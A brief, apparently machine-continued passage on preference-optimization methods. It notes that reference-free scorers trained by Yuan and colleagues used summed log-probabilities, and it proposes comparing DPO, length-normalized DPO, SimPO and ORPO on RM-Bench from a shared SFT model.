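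The mathematical scorers that Yuan and colleagues trained without a reference used summed log-probabilities rather than SimPO's average or ORPO's log-odds, so they don't settle the question either. A fairer test would be to train models with DPO, length-normalized DPO, SimPO and ORPO from the same SFT model on the same pairs, then evaluate each on RM-Bench using the score from its own loss.
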